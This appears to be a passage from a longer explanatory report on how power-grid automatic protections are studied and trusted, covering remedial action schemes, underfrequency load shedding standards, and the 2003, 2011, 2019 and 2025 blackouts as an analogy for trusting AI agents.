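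When a scheme exists only for extreme events, the requirements are stricter about wrong actions than about missed ones. Such a scheme needs no backup, because the grid does not have to survive those events. But it still has to pass the test for inadvertent operation, because an optional safeguard must not add a serious danger.

Planners must also check that each scheme works alongside other schemes and relays. WECC warns that two schemes may be set to disconnect the same customers. If both act at once, those customers' demand is removed only once, and the total reduction may be too small. A scheme that rearranges the grid also changes how much current a later short circuit would draw, so relays set for the old arrangement may respond incorrectly to the fault.

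The Jim Bridger scheme has a direct link to Idaho Power's scheme, which can signal it to trip 350 or 700 MW of generation when lines fail in Idaho. After these signals have tripped two units' worth of generation, the Jim Bridger scheme blocks any more of them for the rest of a 30-minute window. Without that limit, a fault in Idaho Power's equipment could shut down much of the plant.

### Lighter rules for schemes that can do little harm

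Planners can skip the single-component tests for limited impact schemes. To qualify, a scheme must not contribute to a spreading outage or instability. Henneberg and Erwin explain that this condition excludes even a scheme that would be only one of several causes, if the disturbance would not have happened without it.

A typical candidate is a scheme that trips a generator to relieve one overloaded line. Its owner must show that the grid could lose the generator at any time without trouble, and that an overload would stay within a known area if the scheme failed. The *reliability coordinator*, which oversees grid security across a wide region, then decides whether the scheme qualifies. According to FERC's order, the grid must still meet every requirement of TPL-001.

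NERC accepted some older schemes as limited impact from the start because WECC had already classed them as local. WECC's category was for schemes whose failure to operate would not cut off 300 MW of demand or 1,000 MW of generation, among other conditions. Its criteria did not cover inadvertent operation, as the new definition does, so a local scheme might have kept its lighter obligations for some years before anyone tested it against the full definition.

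### Independent review and the record of operations

Owners want their schemes approved because a scheme lets them sell more power or avoid building a line. Before a new RAS goes into service, its owner must therefore send the reliability coordinator a description of its logic, the studies behind it, and an account of what would happen if it failed or acted inadvertently. The coordinator normally has four months to respond, and the owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds. NERC chose reliability coordinators as reviewers because they see a wide area and are less likely to have a stake in the scheme. NERC recommends a panel with experience in planning, operations, protection and communications.

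After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, its owner has 120 days to analyze what happened. The owner must establish whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether the response solved the problem, and whether it had any harmful side effects. A scheme may respond as designed and still not solve the problem, which would point to an error in the study rather than the equipment. If the analysis reveals a deficiency, the owner must produce, within six months, a plan to correct it.

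Schemes that rarely operate produce few such reports, so owners must also test them at least every six years, or every 12 for limited impact schemes. They can test a scheme in segments if a complete test would be impractical. A correct operation on the real grid also counts as a test of the parts involved.

### Why the warrant expires

A scheme can become unsafe without anyone changing it. In the example with five sites of 50 MW, suppose demand grows to 90 MW at one site and falls to 40 MW at each of the others. The scheme still disconnects 250 MW if every site responds. But if the largest site fails to respond, the scheme disconnects only 160 MW, which is 40 MW less than the grid needs.

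PRC-012-2 therefore requires planners to evaluate every RAS at least once every five years. They have to confirm that it still solves the problem it was designed to solve, avoids conflicts with other schemes, and passes the tests for component failure and inadvertent operation. For a limited impact scheme, they also check whether it still belongs in that class. NERC allows planners to evaluate a scheme sooner if the grid changes materially.

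At Jim Bridger, the change was the addition of wind farms in eastern Wyoming and a new 500 kV line to carry their power toward the plant. The path to the west kept its 2,400 MW rating, so coal and wind had to share that capacity. On a windy day, the path could be heavily loaded while the coal units ran at low output. Tripping two of those units, the most the scheme allowed, might then remove too little power.

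The engineers had to redo much of the work described so far. They added the wind farms to the list of units that the scheme could trip, up to a planned maximum of 627 MW. Because the farms are farther away, tripping them does less to steady the path. In one simulation, tripping 627 MW of wind generation produced about the same voltages as tripping 497 MW of coal generation, a ratio of 1.26. The engineers adopted a factor of 1.3. Under the deadlines set by new studies, the coal units still had to trip within five cycles for the most severe faults, but the wind farms could take up to eight.

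PacifiCorp installed the upgrade on one of the two systems at a time, so the other could keep protecting the grid. Engineers watched each upgraded system's calculations and decisions for a short period before they let it trip anything. The installation took four weeks.

PNNL's restudy was only about two years old when Shah and colleagues described this upgrade, but it had used operating data and a planning case from 2017. Fan and colleagues had listed the growth of wind power and major new lines as future work. Their coefficients might have been excellent for the 2017 grid and still have needed revision by 2021.

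Since then, PacifiCorp has converted two of the plant's four coal units to natural gas and plans to fit the other two with carbon capture by 2030 or 2032, according to WyoFile's *PacifiCorp throws lifeline to one Wyoming power plant*. The generators may behave much as before during a fault. But if the gas units run at different hours, or the capture equipment uses some of the plant's power, the scheme will have to handle combinations of power flows that used to be rare.

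More wind and solar power could also affect how well schemes recognize faults. WECC expects little effect on schemes that only detect whether a line is open, but is more concerned about those that identify the type of fault. Inverters feed less current into a short circuit than traditional generators do, so relays may take longer to recognize the fault. Jim Bridger's scheme sorts faults by severity and allows the relays about 16 milliseconds to recognize them. The plant's large generators supply plenty of current nearby while they are running, so the concern would grow if they ran less often.

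Engineers can sometimes restore a scheme's justification by changing only a threshold. If a five-year evaluation shows that a scheme should arm at 450 MW instead of 500 MW, the owner can make the change without another independent review, because NERC does not count it as a functional modification. Owners can therefore correct thresholds quickly, but the reliability coordinator may not examine the new threshold before the scheme uses it. A wrong threshold could make the scheme trip generators needlessly or leave it unarmed when the grid needs it.

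## Preparing load shedding for a shortage of any cause

The Jim Bridger scheme responds only to events its designers listed, whereas underfrequency load-shedding relays respond to low frequency whether the cause is lightning, a software fault or a combination of failures that nobody foresaw. Underfrequency load shedding is therefore the strongest precedent on the grid for letting equipment respond to unforeseen events, as an AI agent would often have to do.

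Engineers still study load shedding in advance, but they study shortages of different sizes instead of the events that might cause them. They need to know whether the relays can disconnect enough customers before frequency falls so low that the remaining power plants shut down to avoid damage.

### How fast frequency falls

After a power plant fails, the energy stored in the remaining generators determines how fast they slow down. A rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing by 1 percent releases about 2 percent of the energy. Frequency is proportional to speed, so if the generators store energy E at the normal frequency f₀, a small fall in frequency, df, releases 2E × df ÷ f₀. Over a short time dt, the energy released must equal the missing energy, which is the power shortage multiplied by dt.

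Dividing the shortage and the stored energy by the grid's total demand gives a common form of the *swing equation*:

df/dt = −ΔP × f₀ ÷ (2H)

Here df/dt is the rate at which frequency changes, in hertz per second, and ΔP is the shortage as a fraction of demand. H, the *inertia constant*, is how many seconds the stored energy alone could supply the whole demand. The minus sign means that a shortage makes frequency fall.

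Suppose a 60-hertz grid suddenly loses generation equal to a quarter of its demand, so ΔP is 0.25, and H is 4 seconds. Frequency begins to fall at 0.25 × 60 ÷ 8, or 1.875 hertz per second, and reaches 59.5 hertz in 0.27 seconds. If H is 2 seconds, the rate doubles to 3.75 hertz per second and the time halves to 0.13 seconds.

Relays and breakers need a similar amount of time. WECC's *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025) gives them a combined limit of 14 cycles, or 0.233 seconds. It also lists the steps of the main western plan, in which relays disconnect 5.3 percent of demand at 59.1 hertz, then 5.9, 6.5, 6.7 and 6.7 percent at 58.9, 58.7, 58.5 and 58.3 hertz, for a total of 31.1 percent.

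The swing equation shows how much the delay matters in this plan. The results below assume that every step takes the full 14 cycles, no more generators trip, and only load shedding reduces the shortage until it is below 1 percent.

| | H = 4 seconds | H = 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency when the first customers lose power | 58.66 Hz | 58.23 Hz |
| Steps already triggered by then | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
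| Lowest frequency | About 58.3 Hz | About 57.9 Hz |
| Demand disconnected | 24.4% | 31.1% |

With the higher inertia, the relays disconnect almost exactly the right amount of demand. With the lower inertia, frequency falls past all five thresholds before the first breaker opens. The relays then disconnect more than the shortage requires, by 6.1 percent of demand, and frequency starts to rise.

The calculation leaves out the drop in demand that occurs because many motors use less power as frequency falls. European engineers assume that this drop is about 2 percent per hertz. Including it raises the lowest frequency in the second case from 57.9 hertz to just above 58.0 hertz, the lowest value that the North American standard allows. Such a small effect can decide whether a plan passes, so engineers use full simulations to judge plans and formulas like this one for rough estimates.

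### How engineers choose the steps

ENTSO-E's *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014) explains the load-shedding thresholds for continental Europe's 50-hertz grid. Shedding starts at 49.0 hertz, which leaves power plants a full hertz to stop the fall in frequency with their reserves. The last step is at 48.0 hertz because generators can keep running only down to about 47.5 hertz.

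Generators can tolerate low frequency only for a limited time. An older set of WECC rules requires their protection to keep them connected for at least 3 minutes at 59.4 hertz, 30 seconds at 58.4 hertz, 7.5 seconds at 57.8 hertz and 0.75 seconds at 57.3 hertz. If load shedding is too slow, generators start to disconnect and the shortage grows.

Engineers in Great Britain changed their load-shedding steps in 2007 for this reason. The steps had run from 48.8 down to 47.0 hertz, and a review panel feared that the lower ones would come too late in an extreme event. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) gives the present settings, nine steps between 48.8 and 47.8 hertz. In England and Wales, these steps can disconnect 60 percent of demand.

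The size of each step is a compromise. ENTSO-E simulated 15 alternative plans, each with four to ten steps, against losses equal to 1 to 60 percent of demand. A plan did well if frequency settled within 0.1 hertz of normal and stayed below 50.2 hertz, the level at which some solar panels disconnect. One plan started with a step of 2 percent and increased to steps of 10 percent. It coped with large losses at peak demand when no wind or solar power was running, but it never gave an acceptable result for losses below 10 percent, which are much more likely. The settings then in use disconnected about 13 percent of demand at 49.0 hertz, and frequency ended up too high after the smaller losses.

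Relays could act sooner if they measured how fast frequency was falling instead of waiting for it to reach a threshold. But a nearby short circuit can disturb that measurement and trigger load shedding when the grid has no shortage. ENTSO-E therefore recommends the method only for operators that regularly import a lot of power.

Some plans include slower steps to correct the result of the fast ones, so the fast steps don't have to match the shortage exactly. NWPP's *Underfrequency Load Shedding and Restoration Program*, the 2008–2009 plan of a group of utilities in the Northwest, disconnects another 2.3 percent of demand if frequency stays at 59.3 hertz for 15 seconds. If frequency rises too far, relays reconnect customers, starting with 1.1 percent of demand after 30 seconds at 60.5 hertz.

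ENTSO-E had better evidence for its model than the PNNL team had for Jim Bridger, because it could compare the model with a real emergency. On November 4, 2006, the European grid split, leaving its western part about 9 gigawatts (GW) short of the 190 GW demanded. Falling frequency then tripped another 10.9 GW of generation. The simulated frequency closely followed the recorded one. However, the model uses a single average frequency for the whole area and does not calculate voltages, so the comparison supports only its predictions about frequency.

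### What the North American standard requires

NERC's standard for load shedding is PRC-006, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, and version 5 has applied since April 2021. It requires planners to start by identifying *islands*, parts of the grid that might break away and have to balance supply and demand on their own. Planners must consider past events and system studies when they choose islands. They must also include any island that a protection scheme would create on purpose, and one that covers their whole region or interconnection.

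The load shedding program must then work in simulations of each island for any imbalance up to 25 percent. NERC defines the imbalance as demand minus generation, divided by demand. An island with 10,000 MW of demand and 7,500 MW of generation has an imbalance of 25 percent, whichever power plants are missing, so planners can use a single number instead of a long list of possible failures. The standard does not cover larger shortages, which are quite possible in an island that was importing a third of its power when it broke away.

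The simulated frequency has to stay above 58.0 hertz for the first two seconds. The limit then rises gradually, to about 58.4 hertz at 10 seconds and 58.85 hertz at 60 seconds. The simulation can end earlier if frequency settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz. Frequency also has to stay below an upper limit, which starts at 61.8 hertz and comes down to 60.7 after 30 seconds, so a program can fail by disconnecting too many customers.

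NERC also limits the ratio of voltage to frequency at larger power plants, because a high ratio overheats generators and transformers. The ratio can't exceed 1.18 times its normal value for more than two seconds in total, or 1.10 times for more than 45 seconds.

Planners must repeat the assessment by dynamic simulation at least every five years, and the model must include generators that would trip early. If a real island forms and frequency falls far enough to trigger load shedding, they have one year to evaluate how the equipment and the program performed. If they find deficiencies, they must reassess the design within two years of the event. A program that fails an assessment needs a corrective plan.

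### How the western program passed

WECC's *Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2022) reported that two simulations with a 25 percent imbalance failed before the end of the required period, and concluded that the load shedding plan for western North America might not conform to the standard. In the next round of simulations, frequency in the northern island fell below 58.0 hertz.

WECC's corrective plan identified a possible reason. In the simulated summer case, relays could disconnect only 25.6 percent of the northern island's demand, although the two plans in use there require 28.0 and 31.1 percent. Northern utilities generally have their highest demand in winter and check their programs at that peak, so they may have too few customers connected to the relays in summer. The model could also be wrong, because a simulated relay can lose its connection to a load or line when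 someone renames it.

The engineers planned to make corrections in three phases, first improving the simulations, then adding relays where utilities fell short, and finally raising the requirements for everyone. Anderst, who chairs the group responsible for the study, announced in *Under Frequency Load Shedding Work Group Update* (2026) that the first phase had succeeded and the other two were not required.

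WECC's *2024-2026 Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2026) describes the successful study, which simulated imbalances of 10, 20 and 25 percent in two islands that engineers had chosen years earlier from 14 candidates. The first simulations ended in voltage collapse. The engineers corrected data and improved models, but they also switched some models off and, in several cases, delayed part of the loss of generation. The summer cases at 20 and 25 percent required this delay for both islands.

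A delay may be realistic, because a grid is unlikely to lose a quarter of its generation all at once. But it also makes the test easier, and the engineers added it after the harder version had failed. Some northern utilities still had less demand connected to relays than their plans require, and some power plants still exceeded the limits on voltage relative to frequency. The study gives reasonable support for the claim that the program controls frequency, but weaker support for the claim that nothing else would go wrong.

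Crane (2026), in *Notice of Ballot Pool Formation and Ballot for project WECC-0157*, explains that the western version of PRC-006 had accidentally left out the requirement on plans to correct such problems. WECC was still collecting comments on the amendment in June 2026, according to its *Unofficial Comment Form* (2026).

### Great Britain, August 9, 2019

An unlikely series of failures tested the British grid's load shedding one summer afternoon. At 4:52 p.m., lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. Relays disconnected the line within 74 milliseconds and it returned to service about 20 seconds later, so the strike should have had little further effect.

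On 9 August 2019, the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW of output because its control system became unstable. The Little Barford gas plant lost another 244 MW when a steam turbine shut down because its speed sensors gave conflicting readings. Small generators on local networks lost a further 150 MW. *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (National Grid ESO, 2019) puts the total loss at 1,131 MW. National Grid ESO, which ran the grid, held enough reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, the output of the largest single source of power at the time.

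| Time after the strike | Event | Generation lost so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Wind farm, steam turbine and small generators | 1,131 MW | Falling from 50.0 Hz |
| Moments later | More small generators trip because frequency is falling fast | 1,481 MW | Still falling |
| 25 seconds | Reserves stop the fall | About 1,500 MW | 49.1 Hz |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips | About 1,800 MW | Falling again from 49.2 Hz |
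| 76 seconds | First step of load shedding | At least 1,990 MW | 48.8 Hz |
| Under 5 minutes | Operators bring in more power | Another 187 MW | 50.0 Hz |

The figure of 1,990 MW comes from the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the energy regulator. Ofgem included about 300 MW of smaller losses that National Grid ESO had left out of its running total. So the grid had lost about twice the amount its reserves were held to cover.

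Only the first of the nine steps operated. Frequency was back above 48.8 hertz within 200 milliseconds, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes. Ofgem reports that 892 MW of demand and 1.15 million customers were disconnected, while National Grid ESO reports 931 MW. The relays worked without any information about the wind farm's controls or the turbine's sensors.

*An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) found, however, that large-scale customer disconnections would not have been needed if more of the reserves bought by National Grid ESO had delivered their power. Load shedding served its purpose as a last resort by making up for the failures of other equipment.

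It also relieved the transmission grid of only about 350 MW, although it disconnected 892 MW of demand. Ofgem infers that about 550 MW of small generators stopped at the same time. The committee thinks load shedding most likely disconnected them, because they were on the same local lines as the customers. If a line serves 10 MW of demand and its solar panels are producing 6 MW, opening its breaker relieves the grid of only 4 MW. If the panels are producing 12 MW, opening the breaker makes the shortage 2 MW worse.

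The relays also disconnected two hospitals, a water treatment works and Newcastle airport. British rules do not require network companies to spare essential services, and a relay that measures only frequency operates the same way whichever customers it disconnects. Engineers therefore have to decide whether to spare essential services when they choose where to install the relays.

This is one success, and the committee found only one other time in the previous 25 years, in May 2008, when losses on this scale coincided. The first step has now worked on the real British grid, but the evidence for the deeper steps, meant to prevent a total collapse, still comes mainly from simulation.

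### When a symptom is enough

Other devices also responded to symptoms that evening and made the situation worse. Small generators have relays that shut them down if their local network is cut off from the main grid, because a running generator could endanger people working on that network. Some older relays detect this by checking whether frequency is changing faster than 0.125 hertz per second. On August 9, frequency fell that fast because of the shortage, and 350 to 430 MW of generation shut down unnecessarily. Dozens of trains stopped when frequency dropped below 49 hertz, and many could not restart until a technician arrived.

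The generator relays responded to a symptom as if it had one cause when it actually had another. A load shedding relay can work without identifying which plant failed or why, because low frequency means that the grid has been short of power, and disconnecting demand reduces the shortage whatever caused it. Engineers therefore know before the event that demand should be disconnected, and only the amount is uncertain.

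Two other features keep the study manageable. Each relay measures one quantity, which is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so relays in hundreds of substations can act together without communicating. The relays also have few possible actions. If the five steps of the western plan operate in order, the program can end in only six ways, from no steps to all five. Engineers can simulate shortages of every size up to 25 percent and see which of the six outcomes each one produces. They also know that an unnecessary operation would disconnect at most 31.1 percent of demand.

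Load shedding can therefore be justified by measuring one quantity, knowing which way to correct it and having a small set of actions to choose from, without listing the possible causes of a shortage. Simulations provide the remaining evidence by showing that the steps are large and fast enough.

This justification applies only when the grid's problem is a shortage of power. Frequency is a poor indicator of an overloaded line or a voltage outside its limits, and a grid can be close to collapse from either while its frequency is normal. The relays then do nothing until generators begin to trip, which may be too late.

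It also assumes that disconnecting customers helps. It may not help where local lines have many solar panels. It may also not help when voltage is already high, because lightly loaded lines tend to push voltage up further. WECC's latest assessment recommends investigating the high voltages that appeared in its simulations after generators tripped and relays disconnected load. The 2025 Iberian blackout began with high voltage, and load shedding could not prevent the grid's collapse.

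## When automatic actions met conditions the studies had left out

On April 28, 2025, load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but more than 50 million people still lost power. An automatic action's *studied envelope* is the range of grid conditions and actions that its advance studies cover. Investigators of the 2003, 2011 and 2025 blackouts reconstructed what devices did outside that range, and in some cases found that nobody had studied the action at all.

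### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The high voltage came from an excess of *reactive power*, the energy that many kinds of equipment take from the grid during part of each cycle and return during the rest. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Most wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.

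Just after 12:32 p.m., large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW within 48 seconds. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this changed the reactive power by about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), assuming a typical setting at the plants. Voltage rose, and at 12:32:57 overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada. The trip removed 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so voltage rose again. Each trip made the next more likely, and about 19 seconds later plants producing 727 MW tripped near Badajoz, followed almost immediately by another 928 MW in several provinces.

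Load shedding relays could not respond to any of this, because they measure frequency. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) explains that voltage depends mainly on local conditions, while frequency depends on the balance of the whole connected grid. The peninsula was still connected to France, and imports were replacing the lost generation, so frequency did not begin to fall until about 12:33:19, when Iberian generators fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

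The relays then acted quickly, disconnecting 2,037 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants by 12:33:20.8, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025). Frequency fell past the second of six thresholds for disconnecting customers at about the same moment, and past the sixth 1.3 seconds later. The fall slowed for about half a second. Then more generators tripped, with no disconnection steps left to offset them, and by 12:33:30 the Spanish mainland had no voltage.

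Load shedding may even have raised the voltage further. Disconnecting customers lightens the load on lines and stops those customers from absorbing any reactive power. Enlit reports that the Spanish committee thought load shedding might have contributed in this way. Albustami and Taha also count the disconnection of customers and pumps among the changes that raised voltage in the final minute.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary of the official European investigation, is more cautious: it lists a further loss of reactive absorption by "load & generators" in the chain of causes, but doesn't attribute that loss to load shedding or estimate the effect. Voltages of 465 and 485 kV were measured on the 400 kV grid around the time of the last load-shedding steps. However, generators were tripping in the same second, so the effect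 of load shedding can't be separated from theirs in these readings. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, considered load shedding on the transmission grid correct but lacked the information to assess it on local networks.

Load shedding did not start the collapse, because overvoltages were already widespread and the peninsula had already lost synchronism with Europe before it disconnected the first pump. The best-supported conclusion is that load shedding could not correct the problem and may have made it somewhat worse.

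This blackout challenges trust in advance study because engineers had studied the grid beforehand. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations that morning had found it secure against the loss of any single element. EPRI, a power industry research institute, notes that operators used day-ahead and real-time simulation to plan for voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the load shedding plans also met their requirements, but their designers had prepared mainly for shortages of generation.

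At least ten power plant trips broke the rules, with some plants disconnecting at too low a voltage or without the required delay. Even plants that followed the rules left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Many small rooftop solar systems, which operators could not see, also tripped.

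Operators also saw only the transmission voltage in the control room, but Albustami and Taha point out that overvoltage relays often measure voltage inside a plant or on its local network, where it can be different. A simulation could therefore show a safe transmission voltage while a relay behind the transformer was about to trip.

Shunt reactors can lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, which was too slow to help in the last 38 seconds. After the existing automation failed, ENTSO-E's panel recommended switching reactors automatically and adapting defense plans to fast changes in voltage.

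### Arizona and Southern California, September 8, 2011

The problem was more basic in the western American blackout of 2011, because two automatic schemes had gone into service without adequate study. At about 3:27 on a hot afternoon, a 500 kV line in Arizona tripped, cutting a major route for power to San Diego. The grid should have survived the loss of one line, and this line had tripped several times before, most recently in July, without causing a wider outage. This time, about 2.7 million customers lost power within 11 minutes.

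The power the line had carried moved to other routes. Some went through the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility in the desert east of San Diego. Some went through Path 44, a group of five 230 kV lines running south to San Diego from the San Onofre nuclear plant.

Each route had an automatic scheme. A RAS on the S Line, which connects IID to San Diego's grid, tripped generators in Mexico when more than 269 MW flowed toward IID, and also opened the line if the flow stayed too high. At San Onofre, a *separation scheme* disconnected all five lines of Path 44 if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes.

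| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 3:32:10 | A third IID transformer trips, after two in the first minute | About 7,200 amperes |
| 3:36:40 | Transformers near Yuma trip | 7,800 |
| 3:37:55 | An IID line trips, so IID's southern network draws all its power through San Diego | 8,400 |
| 3:37:58 | The RAS trips 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 3:38:02 | The RAS opens the S Line | 8,700 |
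| 3:38:21 | The separation scheme disconnects the path | 0 |

The RAS worsened the loading because San Diego had been relying on the Mexican generators and, without them, drew more power from the north. The scheme had operated as its settings required. It was meant to protect a transformer at IID's El Centro substation, but that transformer was loaded to only 38 percent of its normal rating, and its own protection would not have tripped it below 178 percent.

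The Imperial Irrigation District (IID) had chosen the settings for the remedial action scheme (RAS) without studying whether they were compatible with its transformer protection. San Diego Gas & Electric, which installed the settings, checked them only against its own equipment. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) classed the RAS as a local scheme, so nobody reviewed it periodically. IID had since installed another transformer at El Centro, and investigators questioned whether the scheme was still needed.

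Southern California Edison, which owned the separation scheme, had never studied its effect on the wider grid. It classed the scheme as a "safety net", a last defense against extreme events, and believed safety nets did not require study. It also did not submit the scheme to WECC for review. It therefore did not know that separating the lines would shut down both San Onofre reactors.

No control room operators were monitoring the 8,000-ampere limit. Operators at CAISO knew that Path 44 was above its ordinary limit of 2,500 MW and thought they had 30 minutes to bring it down. They were starting power plants that needed 10 to 20 minutes. Nobody told San Diego Gas & Electric to disconnect demand, though it could have disconnected about 240 MW in two to two and a half minutes.

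IID had a study that predicted part of the sequence. According to its plan for the day, losing two transformers would overload and trip a third. IID intended to start gas turbines after the first two transformers failed, but did not have enough time. It had also mistakenly set the third transformer's relay to trip at 207 percent of its rating instead of 120 percent, which delayed the trip by about four minutes.

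Investigators later rebuilt the event in a dynamic simulation that closely matched the recorded flows on Path 44, then changed one action at a time. If the RAS had opened the S Line but left the generators running, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amperes. The separation scheme might not have acted, and San Diego would probably have kept its power. If the RAS had done nothing, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amperes, the separation scheme would still have operated, and San Diego would still have lost power.

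Investigators also simulated what would happen if the separation scheme acted for no reason. When demand in San Diego was above about 3,500 MW, this could cause a voltage collapse and a blackout. Demand had exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010, or about a tenth of the year. Investigators recommended that the scheme's owner consider taking it out of service until the owner could show that the risk was acceptable.

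Load shedding could not save the area that the separation scheme had cut off. The scheme equates 8,000 amperes with 3,100 MW, and at that rate the last recorded current corresponds to almost 3,400 MW of lost imports. Customers in the area had been using roughly 6,800 MW, so the shortage was about half of demand, twice the largest shortage that planners must now simulate. Every load-shedding step operated, but generators in Mexico were tripping at the same time, and the frequency stopped falling only briefly, near 57.2 hertz. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Czech Republic, where ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) attributes the collapse of an isolated area to a shortage too large for load shedding to correct.

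WECC's policy in 2011 was to operate the grid only in conditions that engineers had studied. WECC inferred from this that no single failure could start a spreading outage, so it identified none of the special limits that guard against one. Before the line tripped, Path 44 was at 59 percent of its rating and the line itself was below 80 percent. The studies behind those ratings had left out the two schemes and the effect of IID's lower-voltage network. The grid was therefore operating in conditions that had not been studied, even though every power flow on the major paths was within its rating.

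Three weeks later, WECC broadened its definition of a remedial action scheme (RAS) to include safety nets and local schemes. PRC-012-2, the later standard for these schemes, also requires planners to test what happens if a scheme operates when it shouldn't.

### Relays that responded to overload as a fault, 2003

The loss of the IID line sent Path 44 above 8,000 amperes. The line tripped because of a weakness that engineers had known about since the blackout of August 14, 2003, when an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

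The relays involved divide voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls, and the relay trips the line when the ratio is low enough. Many lines also have a backup function, called *zone 3*, that acts after a delay if a relay farther away fails to clear a fault. It has to detect distant faults, so it trips at a higher ratio.

A 345 kV line has about 199 kV between each conductor and the ground. At 1,000 amperes, the ratio of voltage to current is 199 ohms. If other lines fail, the current might rise to 2,500 amperes while the voltage drops by 10 percent, and the ratio falls to 72 ohms. In a simplified case, a zone 3 relay that acts below 80 ohms would trip the line even though the line has no fault.

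In Ohio in 2003, a zone 3 relay disconnected the heavily loaded Sammis–Star line. Its power shifted to other lines, more relays disconnected those, and the outage spread across the Northeast. Engineers had set the relays to detect faults without allowing enough for heavy load at low voltage. NERC later adopted a standard that requires utilities to check relay settings against such loads, but in the 2011 blackout some lines still had too little margin.

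### The ordinary record

Most automatic actions cause no such trouble. NERC collects reports of *misoperations*, in which protection equipment trips something unnecessarily or fails to trip when it should. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations.

In the last quarter of 2025, WECC counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in western North America, a rate of 4.3 percent. The western rate for all of 2024 was 4.55 percent, the lowest in five years. In the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region, ReliabilityFirst counted 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations in 2024, or 7.22 percent, down from more than 11 percent in 2016–2019. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6 percent for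 the central region in 2024 and projects a similar rate for 2025.

Between 1 in 23 and 1 in 14 operations went wrong, and many of the failures had human causes. WECC found that incorrect settings accounted for 41 percent of the western misoperations in 2024. In ReliabilityFirst's region, human error caused 39 percent and equipment failure 44 percent. A NERC working group is preparing a detailed analysis of the 2025 misoperations that will focus on incorrect settings and relay failures (NERC, 2026).

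These rates are difficult to interpret because the denominator counts only operations, so a relay that correctly ignores thousands of harmless disturbances adds nothing to it. A typical relay is therefore much more reliable per year of service than a rate of 4 or 7 percent suggests. The rates also give a trip that affects one small line the same weight as a trip that blacks out a city.

A device can work as designed and still cause harm or fail to help. The S Line RAS, the San Onofre scheme and the Spanish load shedding relays all acted at their chosen settings, so an analyst who checked only whether each device followed its design would count all three as successes.

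The regional figures don't give a separate rate for RAS either, and such a rate would reveal little about a scheme that seldom acts. The San Onofre scheme had no failures on record before it blacked out San Diego on September 8, 2011, because it had never operated.

Other incident statistics can similarly leave out dangerous conditions. During the Iberian blackout, voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds. European rules record a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a repost of part of the official findings. The high voltage that destroyed the grid's balance was therefore not recorded as a violation in Spain.

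### What grid trust rests on

Engineers accept misoperation rates of 4 to 7 percent, so their trust in relays cannot rest only on studies showing that each action would be right. If each operation independently has a 4.3 percent chance of going wrong, a storm that causes 20 operations has a nearly 60 percent chance of causing at least one misoperation. Such storms are common but seldom cause blackouts, because a wrong trip usually disconnects only one element and a backup relay usually operates when another relay fails. This supports the view that trust in grid automation rests mainly on service records, backups and the limited effect of each action.

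That view explains ordinary relays well, but engineers also need studies to know that a wrong trip will do little harm. Losing one line is harmless only if the rest of the grid can carry its power, which they check by simulating the loss. In 2011 they were wrong about one line, and its trip led to a regional blackout. Experience also misled them, since the same line had tripped harmlessly two months earlier under different conditions.

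Defenders of advance study can argue, with strong evidence, that the 2011 schemes failed because nobody had studied them properly. Investigators used ordinary simulation methods, and a test of inadvertent operation revealed a danger that had existed for hundreds of hours a year. The investigators had hindsight, about 500 data requests and more than 20 gigabytes of records, but the owner of the San Onofre scheme only needed to simulate what its own scheme would do, not foresee the whole sequence.

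The Spanish blackout supports this defense less well. Simulations run afterward indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Albustami and Taha also built a screening method that flagged the triggering event on a 2,000-bus test grid designed to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, but they knew which mechanism to look for. They observe that conventional dynamic simulation can reproduce such a cascade when engineers already know the models and the sequence of events.

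Whether a blackout counts against advance studies as a method should depend on whether engineers could have identified the missing condition beforehand. If we treated every blackout as proof only that someone should have done another study, none could count against the method. Engineers clearly could have identified the condition missing from the San Onofre studies, but the answer for Spain is mixed. The European panel found root causes similar to Spain's in a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe, and engineers could have checked the protection settings of large plants. They had much less chance of predicting what thousands of unmonitored rooftop systems would do.

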